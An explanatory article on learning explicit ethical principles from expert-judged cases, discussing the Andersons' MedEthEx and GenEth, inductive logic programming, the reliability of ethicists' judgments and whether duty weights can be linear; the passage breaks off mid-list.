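# Learning explicit ethical principles from cases judged by experts

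## Why learn a written principle from judged cases

Researchers in machine ethics try to make machines behave in ethically acceptable ways. One approach starts with particular cases. Ethicists decide which of two actions is right in each of several dilemmas, and a computer program searches for a general rule that reproduces their verdicts. People can then read the rule, criticise it and apply it to new cases. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, started this work in the early 2000s. Their best-known programs are MedEthEx (2006) and GenEth (2014). More recently, other researchers have used language models to write principles that account for records of human preferences.

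### The opacity charge

Designers can give a machine some morality in two broad ways. Working top-down, they choose an ethical theory and program the machine to apply it. Working bottom-up, they let the machine learn from cases or experience without writing down a theory first. Bottom-up learning is attractive because moral rules tend to need long lists of exceptions. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) gives the example of a ban on killing, which needs exceptions for self-defence and for killing a spider in the house. But if no rules are written down, the machine may give good verdicts while nobody can say why they are good.

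Delphi, for example, is a neural network that the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021 with the paper *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). Its developers trained it on 1.7 million examples of people's judgments about everyday situations, compiled from five crowd-sourced datasets. Given a description of an action, it returns a label (good, bad or discretionary) and a short phrase such as "It's ok". Its developers tested it on examples from the same collection that were not used in training, and *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy* (2023) puts its reported accuracy at about 92 percent.

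Delphi does not return a principle. To find out what it had learned, Fraser and colleagues had to treat it as a black box and give it questionnaires that psychologists had designed for people, with several rewordings of each statement. From the answers they inferred that Delphi ranked individual autonomy above community and religious purity, and care and fairness above loyalty and authority. Some answers did not fit any principle. Delphi rejected every questionnaire item that justified harming someone for a greater good, yet it approved of pulling a switch to divert a runaway streetcar from five workers onto one. It disagreed with the statement that an action can never be wrong if it conforms to tradition, and also with the statement that such an action may be wrong. A user cannot tell whether verdicts like these are justified exceptions or errors, because there is no rule to compare them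 with.

The opacity charge is that a machine that learns morality from examples cannot show what it has learned or on what principle it acts. The Andersons make this charge themselves. In *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a published interview, Michael Anderson describes deep-learning systems as black boxes trained on data nobody has vetted, and doubts that anyone will ever be able to guarantee their ethical behaviour.

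Examining a network's internal activity gives only limited help in identifying the standards it has learned. The philosopher Guarini trained a small network, the Moral Case Classifier, on 59 short descriptions in which one person kills another or allows another to die, and tested it on 267 more. Guarini then ran a statistical analysis of the activity in its 24 hidden units (the internal units between input and output). The analysis suggested that killing counted against an action and that gaining freedom from an imposed burden counted in its favour. One case of killing to escape an imposed burden lay closer to the permissible cases in the network's internal representation, although the network's final output was "impermissible". Guarini calls the standards that the analysis recovered implicit in the network's weights. That seems right, but it means that the stated standard is an analyst's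 interpretation, which other analysts may dispute, and that the network does not use this statement to classify cases.

Anyone deciding whether to rely on a machine needs some reason to expect its next verdict to be sound, and a rule that one can inspect is a stronger reason than a good record on past cases. Some philosophers, however, would not count a missing principle as a defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains that moral generalists think principles are the best way to understand morality and moral particularists deny it. Jonathan Dancy, a thoroughgoing particularist, has suggested that neural networks might help explain how people could learn right from wrong without moral rules. If he is correct, a rule that reproduces ethicists' verdicts is at best a rough summary of them, but one could still inspect it.

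Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, argue that machines need to represent ethical principles explicitly, and they have a program learn such a principle from correct judgments about examples. MedEthEx, for instance, learned that a health-care worker should challenge a patient's refusal of treatment if the refusal is not fully autonomous and would lead to any harm or to a severe loss of benefit. A doctor can object to that rule, perhaps because "any harm" is too low a threshold, but can't object in the same way to 1.7 million examples and a matrix of weights.

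### JEREMY, the utilitarian calculator

The Andersons' first program, JEREMY, was wholly top-down, starting from a theory rather than from cases. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes it as an implementation of hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone affected equally. Jeremy Bentham, one of the theory's founders, thought of this as a kind of arithmetic, which JEREMY carries out.

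For each possible action, the user names the people it would affect and estimates how pleasant the result would be for each of them and how likely that result is. The program converts the first estimate into a number from 2 (very pleasurable) to −2 (very displeasurable), and the second into 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. It multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds the products and recommends the action with the highest total. Such a program makes no arithmetic mistakes and gives nobody extra weight, so Anderson and colleagues concluded that machines can follow the theory at least as well as people who have the same information.

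JEREMY is also as transparent as a program can be. Its failure is therefore instructive, because it shows that a readable principle is not enough. Anderson and colleagues ask four things of a theory that is to guide action:

- It should never imply that the same action is both right and wrong (consistency).
- It should give an answer in any dilemma (completeness).
- People should be able to follow it (practicality).
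- Its verdicts should agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists.

Utilitarianism can meet the first three, but most ethicists think it fails the fourth. Suppose that killing one person would save five others. If a user enters death as very displeasurable, survival as very pleasurable, and both as very likely, each death scores −1.6 and each survival 1.6. Killing then totals 5 × 1.6 − 1.6 = 6.4, and refraining totals 1.6 − 5 × 1.6 = −6.4. JEREMY would recommend the killing, against the common intuition that it is wrong to kill one person to save several. Its designers gave up utilitarianism but kept its practice of grading an action by the intensity and duration of its effects and the number of people affected. Their later programs grade duties this way instead of pleasures.

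### Duties that conflict

Following W. D. Ross (1877–1971), Anderson and colleagues attribute the failure to reliance on a single absolute principle. Ross thought that theories with one ultimate principle oversimplify morality and conflict with intuition, as Pianalto (2023) explains in *W.D. Ross's Ethics of "Prima Facie" Duties*. He instead proposed several prima facie duties, a notion that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) calls the most innovative element of the theory. A prima facie duty binds unless a stronger duty overrides it in the case at hand. For example, a promise creates a real obligation, but the obligation may give way if keeping the promise would cause great harm.

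Ross listed seven such duties and allowed that the list could change. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979) later set out four principles for medicine, three of which come from Ross. The fourth, respect for autonomy, reflects a shift from paternalism towards a more active role for the patient. The Andersons treat all four as prima facie duties.

| Duty | What it asks | Ross's list | Biomedical principles |
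|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Keep promises and agreements | Yes | No |
| Reparation | Make amends for one's wrongs | Yes | No |
| Gratitude | Return favours | Yes | No |
| Justice | Treat people as they deserve; in medicine, distribute care and burdens fairly | Yes | Yes |
| Beneficence | Do good; in medicine, promote the patient's welfare | Yes | Yes |
| Nonmaleficence | Avoid causing harm | Yes | Yes |
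| Self-improvement | Develop one's own talents | Yes | No |
| Respect for autonomy | Do not interfere with a patient's autonomous decisions | No | Yes |

Lists like these are easy to accept but hard to apply when two entries conflict. Anderson and Anderson give an example in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*. You have promised your elderly parents that you will clean out their overflowing gutters today. As you are leaving, a friend whose car has broken down calls to ask for a lift and reminds you that you owe a favour. Fidelity is a reason to help your parents, gratitude is a reason to help your friend, and beneficence is a reason to help both. Ross had no method beyond intuition for resolving such conflicts, and Beauchamp and Childress give no decision procedure either. A doctor whose patient refuses a useful treatment can cite respect for autonomy as a reason to accept the refusal and beneficence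 as a reason to argue against it.

The Andersons think intuition is a poor way to fill this gap. People may have no intuition about a conflict, or their intuitions may differ, and they tend to favour whichever duty suits their own interests. A machine has no intuition to rely on. Judged by the four requirements above, a list of duties without a decision procedure does worse than JEREMY because one duty can make an action right while another makes it wrong, and nothing settles which prevails. A person can also use the list to rationalise what an ethicist would condemn.

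Anderson and colleagues want a rule that takes account of how strongly each duty is at stake in the particular case. In the 2021 interview, both Andersons reject a fixed ranking of duties, like the one Isaac Asimov gave his fictional Three Laws of Robotics, because the duty at the top would become absolute. Michael Anderson's example is a robot's duty to maintain itself, which should come first when nothing else is pressing but should wait when delay in helping the user could cause great harm. Anderson and colleagues also consider fixed numerical weights too crude to express how duties bear on one another.

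The approach depends on whether such a rule exists. Many philosophers who accept several basic duties believe that no finite set of rules could settle every conflict between them, and that the remaining conflicts require moral wisdom. The Andersons suppose only that, for a single type of dilemma, such as a patient refusing treatment, the verdicts on which ethicists already agree follow a rule that nobody has yet stated, and that a machine can extract it. Their method takes the duties from ethical theory and learns from cases how to weigh them.

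### Inductive logic programming

To extract the rule, they chose inductive logic programming (ILP), a form of machine learning that outputs a set of logical rules. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) introduces it with a toy problem about happiness. Alice is a lego builder who enjoys lego, and she is happy. Bob is a lego builder who does not enjoy lego, Claire is an estate agent who does, and Dave is an estate agent who does not. None of these three is happy. Given Alice as a positive example of "happy", the others as negative examples, and the facts about their jobs and tastes, an ILP program can learn the rule that anyone who is a lego builder and enjoys lego is happy.

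Two words describe what makes this a good rule. A rule is complete if it covers all the positive examples and consistent if it covers none of the negative ones. "Everyone who enjoys lego is happy" is complete, since it covers Alice, but it is not consistent, since it covers Claire as well. "Every lego builder who is called Bob is happy" is neither. The learned rule is both. (These are narrower senses than the ones in the list of requirements for an ethical theory: a rule may be complete for four examples and still give no answer in a fifth case.)

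The same method can learn comparisons. Cropper and Dumančić describe its use in drug design, where each positive example was a pair of drugs with the more active one first. From these pairs, the program learned rules, based on chemical structure, for when one drug is better than another. Anderson and colleagues put ethical dilemmas into this form. Their program learns when one action "supersedes" another, meaning it is ethically preferable.

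ILP suits this purpose because people can read its rules and because it can learn from very few examples, sometimes from one. Its logical rules resemble natural language, whereas a neural network trained on the happiness problem would yield a table of numbers. Learning from few examples matters because deep learning lacks the copious data it needs in ethics, as Michael Anderson remarks in the interview. However, someone must first choose the terms in which the program describes its examples. If nobody had recorded who enjoys lego, no rule could have distinguished Alice from Bob.

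### The systems and the procedure

The Andersons' work progressed through four programs. JEREMY applied a theory without learning from cases. MedEthEx, a prototype adviser for health-care workers (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006, *MedEthEx*), learned its rule from judged cases of refused treatment. EthEl uses the same rule in elder care to time medication reminders and to decide when a refusal is serious enough to notify an overseer. GenEth builds its list of duties in dialogue with ethicists instead of starting with a fixed one.

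From MedEthEx onwards the procedure has much the same steps, although its last part can send the researchers back to the beginning:

1. Choose a type of dilemma in which duties conflict, and find cases of it on which ethicists agree. Where they disagree, the program has nothing to learn from.
2. Describe each case in numbers. For every action open to the agent, an ethicist estimates how far the action satisfies or violates each duty, from "very satisfied" to "very violated".
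3. Turn the verdicts into examples. A pair of actions with the preferred one first is a positive case, and the same pair in reverse order is a negative case.
4. Have the ILP program search for a rule that covers every positive case and no negative one.
5. Put the rule into ordinary language and ask whether it makes ethical sense.
6. Test the rule on cases that the program did not see in training, and compare the results with the verdicts of ethicists.
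7. If the rule and the ethicists disagree, add the new case or refine its description, and learn the rule again. The Andersons took this back-and-forth between cases and principles from John Rawls, who later called it reflective equilibrium.

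## Choosing the judges and the cases

The quality of a learned rule is limited by the verdicts it is learned from, so designers must first decide whose judgments to use and on which cases. The Andersons chose ethicists as judges and use only cases on which ethicists agree.

### The consensus requirement

In *GenEth* (2014), Anderson and Anderson argue that a consensus of ethicists should settle the principles that guide autonomous machines, and that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. They answer the view that all value judgments are relative to a society or an individual by arguing that in many particular dilemmas ethicists agree both on what matters and on what to do. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) repeats the restriction but bars decisions where there is no consensus "at present", so the set of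 permitted decisions can change. An op-ed on the World Economic Forum's site, *If Hollywood has taught us anything, it's that robots need ethics* (2016), supports the same restriction on the practical ground that machines acting outside the area of agreement could provoke a backlash.

The Andersons concede that ethicists may not agree in every domain. They expect agreement where autonomous machines are likely to work, such as health care, assisted driving, and search and rescue, because they think we agree more easily on how machines should treat us than on how people should treat one another. They cite no survey for this, but it is somewhat plausible. A care robot has no career, grievances or comfort of its own to weigh against the patient's interests, and such concerns cause much of the conflict between people.

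The claim is weaker when a machine has to choose between people. The World Economic Forum op-ed contrasts an eldercare robot, which looks after one person, with a rescue robot, which has to decide whom to help first. People already disagree about how to make that choice, and using a robot does not make it easier.

For MedEthEx, Anderson and colleagues took verdicts from the work of Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who wrote *Deciding for Others* (1989), a book about making decisions on a patient's behalf. They also took verdicts from their own project's ethicist, whose views, they write, reflect a general consensus. They chose medicine partly because biomedical ethicists agree more often than other applied ethicists do. They chose a dilemma that does not involve justice, the fourth of the biomedical duties, and left for later how far bioethicists agree about justice.

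At this stage, the consensus was the team's own report of what ethicists think. For GenEth, the team also asked five ethicists, including the project's own, about the system's choices, and the ethicists mostly agreed with them.

### Are ethicists the right judges?

In the 2021 interview, Susan Anderson argues that applied ethicists who know the field in question should help work out its principles, because they have an expertise that others lack. Michael Anderson thinks people overlook this expertise because they make ethical decisions every day and cannot see why anyone would need help. He thinks most people's intuitive approach is partial and inconsistent, and misses many of the factors involved.

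John Rawls, from whom the Andersons take their back-and-forth between cases and principles, did not ask for professionals. His *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) gives four marks of a competent moral judge:

- normal intelligence, which need not be more than normal;
- knowledge of how the world works and of the facts of the case;
- reasonableness, which includes looking for reasons on both sides, keeping an open mind and allowing for one's own biases;
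- a sympathetic grasp of the interests in conflict, through experience or imagination.

Rawls deliberately does not choose judges by the principles they accept. He wants to use their verdicts as evidence for principles, so choosing them that way would be circular.

He also restricts which judgments count. The judge must have nothing to gain or fear from the decision, have looked into the facts and feel certain. Other competent judges must reach the same verdict on similar cases, and if they split three ways, none of their verdicts counts. Preferably the case is ordinary and not especially difficult.

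This is close to the Andersons' consensus requirement and supports it, but it doesn't support limiting the judges to ethicists, since a thoughtful nurse or patient could pass all four tests. Two of Rawls's other conditions are also a problem for the Andersons. He excludes hypothetical cases, while they are willing to make up dilemmas. He also excludes verdicts that a judge reaches by systematically applying an ethical principle, because such verdicts cannot test that principle. In one of MedEthEx's training cases, a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic on religious grounds. Anderson and colleagues say the doctor should accept the refusal because a health-care worker must respect a competent adult's fully autonomous decision. If the ethicist decided the case by applying that principle, the program only recovered a principle the ethicist already had.

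### Order, framing and disagreement

Psychologists and philosophers have tested whether training in philosophy makes moral judgment more reliable. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of hypothetical cases in different orders. The order should not affect the right answer, but it changed the answers of all three groups by similar amounts. It also affected which general principles the philosophers later endorsed.

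One possible explanation was that the philosophers had answered carelessly, or that few of them knew these problems well. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested expertise under more favourable conditions. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, including 104 philosophy professors specialising in ethics, and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated two versions of the runaway-trolley problem on a seven-point scale. One was the switch case that Delphi also judged. In the other, a person saves the five by pushing someone into the vehicle's path or dropping them there through a trapdoor.

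Participants then chose between two responses to a disaster. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people. Program A saves 200 for certain, and Program B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Some participants read how many people would be saved, and others read the same outcomes described by how many would die. People usually prefer the safe program in the first wording and the gamble in the second.

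Half of the participants also had to wait 15 seconds before each answer and were told to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. The philosophers showed substantial order and framing effects, no smaller than those of the other academics. The delay did not reduce these effects, and neither did familiarity with the problems, a previously stable opinion or self-reported expertise on the issues. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, reports that later studies have confirmed the findings on order.

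Ethicists could still be useful judges despite these results. Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention earlier studies in which philosophers did unusually well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers, and philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments better than schoolteachers and others did. That is a good reason to ask ethicists which considerations matter in a case, but a weaker reason to treat their verdicts as data. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's own experiments also used famous puzzles on which opinion is divided, whereas the Andersons want cases that nobody finds puzzling.

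The consensus requirement also offers some protection, but only if several ethicists judge the cases in different orders. They will then tend to disagree on any case whose verdict depends on the order, and that case will drop out. Framing is harder to catch, because one wording can push all the judges toward the same verdict when another wording would leave them divided. In another of MedEthEx's training cases, a patient refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months. Anderson and colleagues describe the consequence of refusing both as dying sooner and as losing the chance of a longer life, the two frames that shifted the philosophers' answers.

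Philosophers also disagree openly about ethical theory. In 2009 David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed 1,972 philosophers at leading departments, and 931 replied. About 26 percent accepted or leaned towards deontology (roughly, the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results), 24 percent consequentialism and 18 percent virtue ethics. The Andersons can reply that they need agreement about cases, not theories, and that there is more agreement about cases. In the same survey, 68 percent would divert the trolley and only 8 percent would not. But nearly a quarter gave neither answer, so even this much-discussed case would probably fail a strict test of consensus.

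### Learning from the public instead

The Andersons tried a different set of judges in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* (Awad, Anderson and colleagues, 2020), which starts from a problem with expert committees. A German commission on automated vehicles was clear on uncontroversial matters, such as banning any distinction by age or gender, but vague when values conflicted. One of its rules forbids offsetting victims against one another, then allows that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

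Awad and colleagues took 16 vignettes from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors what a driverless car should do when it cannot avoid killing someone. In one of them, the car will kill two men crossing legally if it continues, or one woman crossing illegally if it swerves. Every vignette sets two people against one, males against females, and legal against illegal crossing. Half involve adults and half involve children. About 1,200 people gave some 15,500 answers, and the researchers took the majority's choice in each vignette as the verdict. Most users of the site were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college, and the researchers say a nationally representative sample would be better.

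They scored each action by whom it spares, with separate scores for persons, females, adults, law-abiding people, males and young people. Δ stands for the first action's score minus the second's. An ILP program then learned that the first action is preferable if either of these holds:

- Δfemale ≥ −3, Δlegal ≥ −2 and Δyoung ≥ −1
- Δmale ≥ 2, Δlegal ≥ −2 and Δyoung ≥ −1

Awad and colleagues summarise the public's policy as sparing the legal over the illegal, and in all 16 vignettes the majority did spare whoever was crossing legally, even when that meant two deaths instead of one. The single condition Δlegal ≥ −2 would therefore have covered every positive case and no negative one. The conditions on sex and age are unnecessary for these vignettes. They result from the program's search, but in a new case they could make the decision depend on the victims' sex, which the German commission wanted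 to forbid. Someone who reads the rule can notice these conditions and remove them.

The researchers also wanted a clearer statement of the policy, so they ran a second learner, Find-S, which starts with the strictest rule and loosens it just enough to admit each positive case. The published rule is Δpersons ≥ −1, Δadults ≥ −1, Δlegal ≥ −3 and Δyoung ≥ 0. Awad and colleagues take it to mean that an action may sacrifice more people if it does better on legality. But Δlegal never falls below −3 in these vignettes, so the legality condition excludes nothing, and in the eight vignettes with adults both actions satisfy the rule.

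The cause seems to be a data mix-up. The researchers' table of the steps uses the verdicts of a made-up policy from an earlier demonstration, which differ from the public's in four of the vignettes with children. With the public's verdicts, the same procedure gives Δlegal ≥ 3, which matches their reading. One advantage of written rules is that people can find such mistakes by hand, although the researchers missed this one.

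Awad and colleagues want experts to choose the features that go into the vignettes, and suggest using citizens' preferences as a tie-breaker when experts cannot agree. They worry that the public may be biased or poorly informed, and that a majority may impose its interests on a minority. They also admit that the experts' choice of features may be biased and may strongly affect the outcome. *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, in the magazine Behavioral Scientist, gives public verdicts a similarly limited role, alongside opinion polls and public comment periods. Proposals for a "collective reflective equilibrium" also use public attitudes as one input to deliberation.

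Susan Anderson explains in the 2021 interview that she and Michael had long opposed letting machines act on their own where lives are at stake, since even ethicists disagree about such decisions. After discussions with Awad, she made an exception for driverless cars. She argues that everyone agrees causing the least harm is a central concern, and she thinks it clear that a world with only driverless cars would have fewer deaths than one with only human drivers. People's fear of the cars is an obstacle, and she thinks it is worth letting the majority decide what a car should do in a fatal situation if that would make people accept them.

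She thinks this is consistent with her old view that only humans should make life-and-death decisions, because humans would have given the cars their rules. It still departs from the consensus requirement, because she gives weight to the public's verdicts on the grounds that they would win acceptance, not that they are likely to be right. A rule learned from them reflects what a majority will tolerate, which may be a good basis for a traffic policy but is not what the Andersons first set out to learn.

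### What the consensus requirement leaves out

Ethicists tend to agree on the easy cases, so a program that learns only from cases on which they agree learns its rule where people need one least. This is especially awkward for the Andersons. They faulted Ross for leaving conflicts between duties to intuition, but the consensus requirement excludes the cases on which intuitions differ.

A rule learned from cases on which ethicists agree can still be applied to cases on which they disagree. Anderson and Anderson count it as a strength that GenEth's principles cover more cases than the program learned from and can give provisional answers to new ones. MedEthEx learned from four of the 18 possible cases of its dilemma, and its rule decides the other 14. A list of thresholds does not show where ethicists would begin to disagree, so a machine that has only the rule will apply it to contested and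 settled cases alike. Anderson and Anderson suggest that each part of a rule might be given a degree of certainty, perhaps based on the size of the majority behind the cases it came from. That would help, but it would require including cases on which the ethicists had split and recording how they split.

It is also hard to tell in advance where ethicists will agree. The team chose medical ethics for MedEthEx because agreement there was relatively high. Eight years later, when Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth in four domains, the same dilemma about a patient who refuses treatment drew the most disagreement. They remarked that machines were less likely to work in that domain because it is so sensitive. This doesn't contradict their earlier choice, since MedEthEx only advises people, but their original example of a suitable dilemma is now near the limit of what they would give to an autonomous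 machine.

The best reply is that the method is meant for narrow domains. Susan Anderson says in the interview that, for the foreseeable future, designers will build autonomous machines for particular domains with a limited number of relevant features, and that a program can learn a principle from the dilemmas likely to come up there. She also thinks the principle should govern everything the machine does, however trivial, because some actions are always better than others. Most of a care robot's choices are trivial ones, such as whether to remind someone about their medication now or in an hour. An ethicist would find many of them easy, but the robot has no common sense, so it needs a rule for them too.

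Where ethicists disagree, the Andersons would leave the decision to people. An adviser like MedEthEx can pass a difficult case to its user, and GenEth can help ethicists see whether they differ over which features are present, how strongly they are present, or how much weight each should have. This is reasonable as long as the machine can recognise a difficult case and a person has time to take it over. A care robot can call a nurse, but a car that is about to hit someone cannot wait for a person to decide. Susan Anderson made an exception to this approach for driverless cars.

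## Describing a case in features and numbers

Before an ILP program can learn from a case, someone has to turn the written case into a few numbers, and anything the numbers leave out cannot affect the rule the program learns. MedEthEx is a simple example because its dilemma has only two actions, three duties and 18 possible cases.

### The dilemma and its scales

A health-care worker recommends a treatment to a competent adult patient, who refuses it. The worker can accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind. Trying again may interfere with a decision that is the patient's to make. But patients sometimes refuse because they are misinformed, frightened or under pressure, and accepting such a refusal may let them come to needless harm.

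So a lot depends on whether the refusal is fully autonomous, for which Anderson and colleagues set three conditions. The patient must understand the medical situation and the likely results of refusing treatment. External constraints, such as pressure from other people or a lack of money, must not weigh too heavily on the decision. Internal constraints, such as pain, the effects of medication, irrational fears, or values that will probably change, must not weigh too heavily either.

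An ethically relevant feature is a property of an action that counts for or against it. MedEthEx uses three: harm, benefit and respect for autonomy. Each has a matching duty. A duty value is a whole number that measures how far an action satisfies the duty (positive) or violates it (negative). Anderson and colleagues gave each value a specific meaning for this dilemma.

| Value | Nonmaleficence (harm) | Beneficence (benefit) | Respect for autonomy |
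|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | Likely to prevent severe harm | Likely to improve the patient's quality of life significantly | The worker accepts the refusal and believes it is fully autonomous |
| +1 | Likely to prevent some harm | Likely to improve it somewhat | The worker accepts the refusal but believes it is not fully autonomous |
| 0 | Unlikely to cause or prevent harm | Neither action is likely to improve it | – |
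| −1 | Likely to cause some preventable harm | The other action would probably have improved it somewhat | The worker tries again to change the patient's mind |
| −2 | Likely to cause severe preventable harm | The other action would probably have improved it significantly | – |

The autonomy scale has only three values. It omits 0 because a refusal always involves autonomy, and −2 because that would mean forcing the treatment on the patient, which is not an option in this dilemma.

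A doctor can use the finished program without knowing these scales. The program asks questions about the patient, and each answer leads either to another question or to a duty value. Anderson and colleagues built a chart of these questions for each duty, using ethicists' knowledge of the dilemma.

### Four cases in numbers

MedEthEx learned from four cases. In one, the antibiotic case mentioned earlier, the patient's religious beliefs are long-standing and the verdict is to accept his refusal.

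Another patient has a virus that must run its course. He refuses a medication that could only relieve some symptoms, because he has heard untrue rumours that it is unsafe. His refusal is not fully autonomous, since it rests on false information, but the doctor should accept it because the drug would do so little good.

In the chemotherapy case, treatment could give a patient with incurable cancer a few more months of life, relatively free of pain. He refuses it because he has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he does not have cancer. The doctor should try again to persuade him.

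The last patient has a very large noncancerous growth on his face. Other people have repeatedly rejected him because of it, and it has damaged his career and social life. He refuses simple, safe surgery because he thinks being an outcast is his lot in life. His doctor is convinced that he refuses out of depression and that surgery could vastly improve his life. Here too, the doctor should try again.

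The table gives the values in the order harm, benefit, autonomy. A duty differential, written Δ, is the difference between two actions' values for the same duty, calculated here as the preferred action's value minus the other's.

| Case | Accept | Try again | Verdict | Differentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | (−2, −2, +2) | (+2, +2, −1) | Accept | (−4, −4, 3) |
| False rumour | (0, −1, +1) | (0, +1, −1) | Accept | (0, −2, 2) |
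| Chemotherapy | (−1, −1, +1) | (+1, +1, −1) | Try again | (2, 2, −2) |
| Facial growth | (0, −2, +1) | (0, +2, −1) | Try again | (0, 4, −2) |

In the antibiotic case, the autonomy differential is 2 − (−1) = 3. A positive differential means that the duty favours the preferred action, and a negative one means that it favours the other action. Each row is a positive case, and reversing its signs gives a negative case.

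The verdicts seem reasonable, but some of the values are open to dispute. For the chemotherapy patient, Anderson and colleagues count dying sooner as a harm and losing the chance of a longer life as a lost benefit. These are arguably one loss described twice, and the scales do not determine which description is right. If the ethicist had counted the loss only as a lost benefit and kept the value at 1, the row would be identical to the false-rumour row, which has the opposite verdict, and no rule could fit both. The ethicist could have avoided this by giving the lost months a 2, judging that they matter more than relief from a virus.

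In the antibiotic case, trying again to persuade the patient gets +2 for harm because it will "likely" prevent his death. But it can only do that if he changes his mind, and he probably won't, because his beliefs are long-standing. If the second conversation is likely to fail, both actions leave him about equally badly off, and the duties hardly conflict.

### The 18 possible cases

The two actions always get opposite values for harm and for benefit, so if accepting the refusal gets −2, trying again gets +2. A case therefore has one of three levels of harm at stake (none, some or severe), one of three levels of benefit, and a refusal that is or is not fully autonomous. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases.

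Anderson and colleagues represent cases as points in a three-dimensional grid with one axis for each duty. The differential on each axis can run from −4 to 4, so the grid has 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 points. The positive cases occupy 18 of these. This description limits every case to three duties and two actions, so the program never had to handle more.

### Ranking and adding

Some people doubt that moral considerations can be put into numbers. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, a paper that defends a utilitarian approach to care robots, illustrates this doubt with a man who arrives fifteen minutes late for a friend's wedding and offers him $15 to make up for it, which would give the friend every reason to be offended. The paper replies that doctors ask patients to rate their pain from 1 to 10, and that most people, after some thought, can give a number or a range.

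This reply works well for MedEthEx, which requires less precise judgments than a pain scale does. A user only has to tell no harm from some harm, and some harm from severe harm. A scale like this only ranks things, though. A pain of 6 is worse than a pain of 3, but nobody knows whether it is twice as bad.

The difference matters when the values are added. The same paper adds up the Andersons' values for a robot deciding whether to remind a patient who is an hour late with her medication and in no danger. The total is −1 for reminding her and 2 for leaving her alone, which seems right. But in the antibiotic case, trying again gets 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 and accepting gets −2 − 2 + 2 = −2, the opposite of the ethicists' verdict.

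Perhaps some duties simply deserve more weight than others. With linear weights, one multiplies each differential by a fixed number for that duty, adds the results and prefers the first action if the total is positive. Let *h*, *b* and *a* be the weights for harm, benefit and autonomy. The four verdicts require:

- antibiotic: −4*h* − 4*b* + 3*a* > 0
- false rumour: −2*b* + 2*a* > 0
- chemotherapy: 2*h* + 2*b* − 2*a* > 0
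- facial growth: 4*b* − 2*a* > 0

The chemotherapy case requires *a* to be less than *h* + *b*, while the antibiotic case requires *a* to be more than four-thirds of *h* + *b*. Both can be true only if *a* is negative. But the false-rumour case requires *b* to be less than *a*, and the facial-growth case requires *b* to be more than half of *a*. These cannot both be true if *a* is negative, because half of a negative number is greater than the number itself. So no linear weights fit all four cases.

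Anderson and colleagues used ILP partly because they concluded that linear weights cannot express how the duties relate to one another. Anderson and Anderson later described this as a formal proof that weights cannot capture the non-linear relationships between duties.

The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on how far apart the values are. Accepting a fully autonomous refusal gets +2 and accepting any other refusal gets +1, though the definitions allow a larger gap. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal gets +7 instead, the autonomy differential in the antibiotic case becomes 7 − (−1) = 8, the other three cases stay the same, and the weights *h* = 3.5, *b* = 2 and *a* = 3 fit all four. The totals are then 2 for the antibiotic, 2 for the rumour, 5 for the chemotherapy and 2 for the facial growth.

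These weights also give the same verdicts as MedEthEx's rule on all 18 cases. That rule is to try again only if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would lead to any harm or a severe loss of benefit. In the next table, each number is the weighted total for accepting rather than trying again, so positive means "accept" and negative means "try again".

| Harm at stake | Not fully autonomous: no benefit | Not fully autonomous: some benefit | Not fully autonomous: large benefit | Fully autonomous: no benefit | Fully autonomous: some benefit | Fully autonomous: large benefit |
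|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 | −2 | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| Some | −1 | −5 | −9 | 17 | 13 | 9 |
| Severe | −8 | −12 | −16 | 10 | 6 | 2 |

Any value above +3, not just +7, allows weights that fit the four training cases, and any value above +5 allows weights that fit all 18. The same weights even fit the four cases on the original scale if trying again gets no credit for preventing a death that it probably won't prevent, since the antibiotic differentials are then (0, 0, 3). So the four verdicts show only that no weights work with the values Anderson and colleagues chose, not that the duties themselves interact non-linearly.

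A jump from +1 to +7 makes a fully autonomous refusal outweigh any harm and lost benefit on the scale. A defender might object that this is an absolute priority rather than a weight, but the learned rule gives such a refusal the same priority.

The calculation also suggests a better argument for ILP. MedEthEx's rule consists of thresholds, such as an autonomy differential of at least 3, which only have to separate higher values from lower ones. If the ethicist had written +7 instead of +2, a threshold of 3 would still have picked out the same cases. Ethicists can often agree that one harm is worse than another without knowing how much worse, and a threshold rule does not require them to know.

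Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit still use weights. In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, they treat the rightness of an action as the result of reasons of different strengths, and their system is meant to estimate those strengths.

### Choices made before any learning

By the time MedEthEx saw its first case, its designers had already made several moral decisions:

- Which duties exist. Justice is missing, and so are the interests of everyone except the patient. If the man who refuses the antibiotic has three small children, his row of numbers stays the same.
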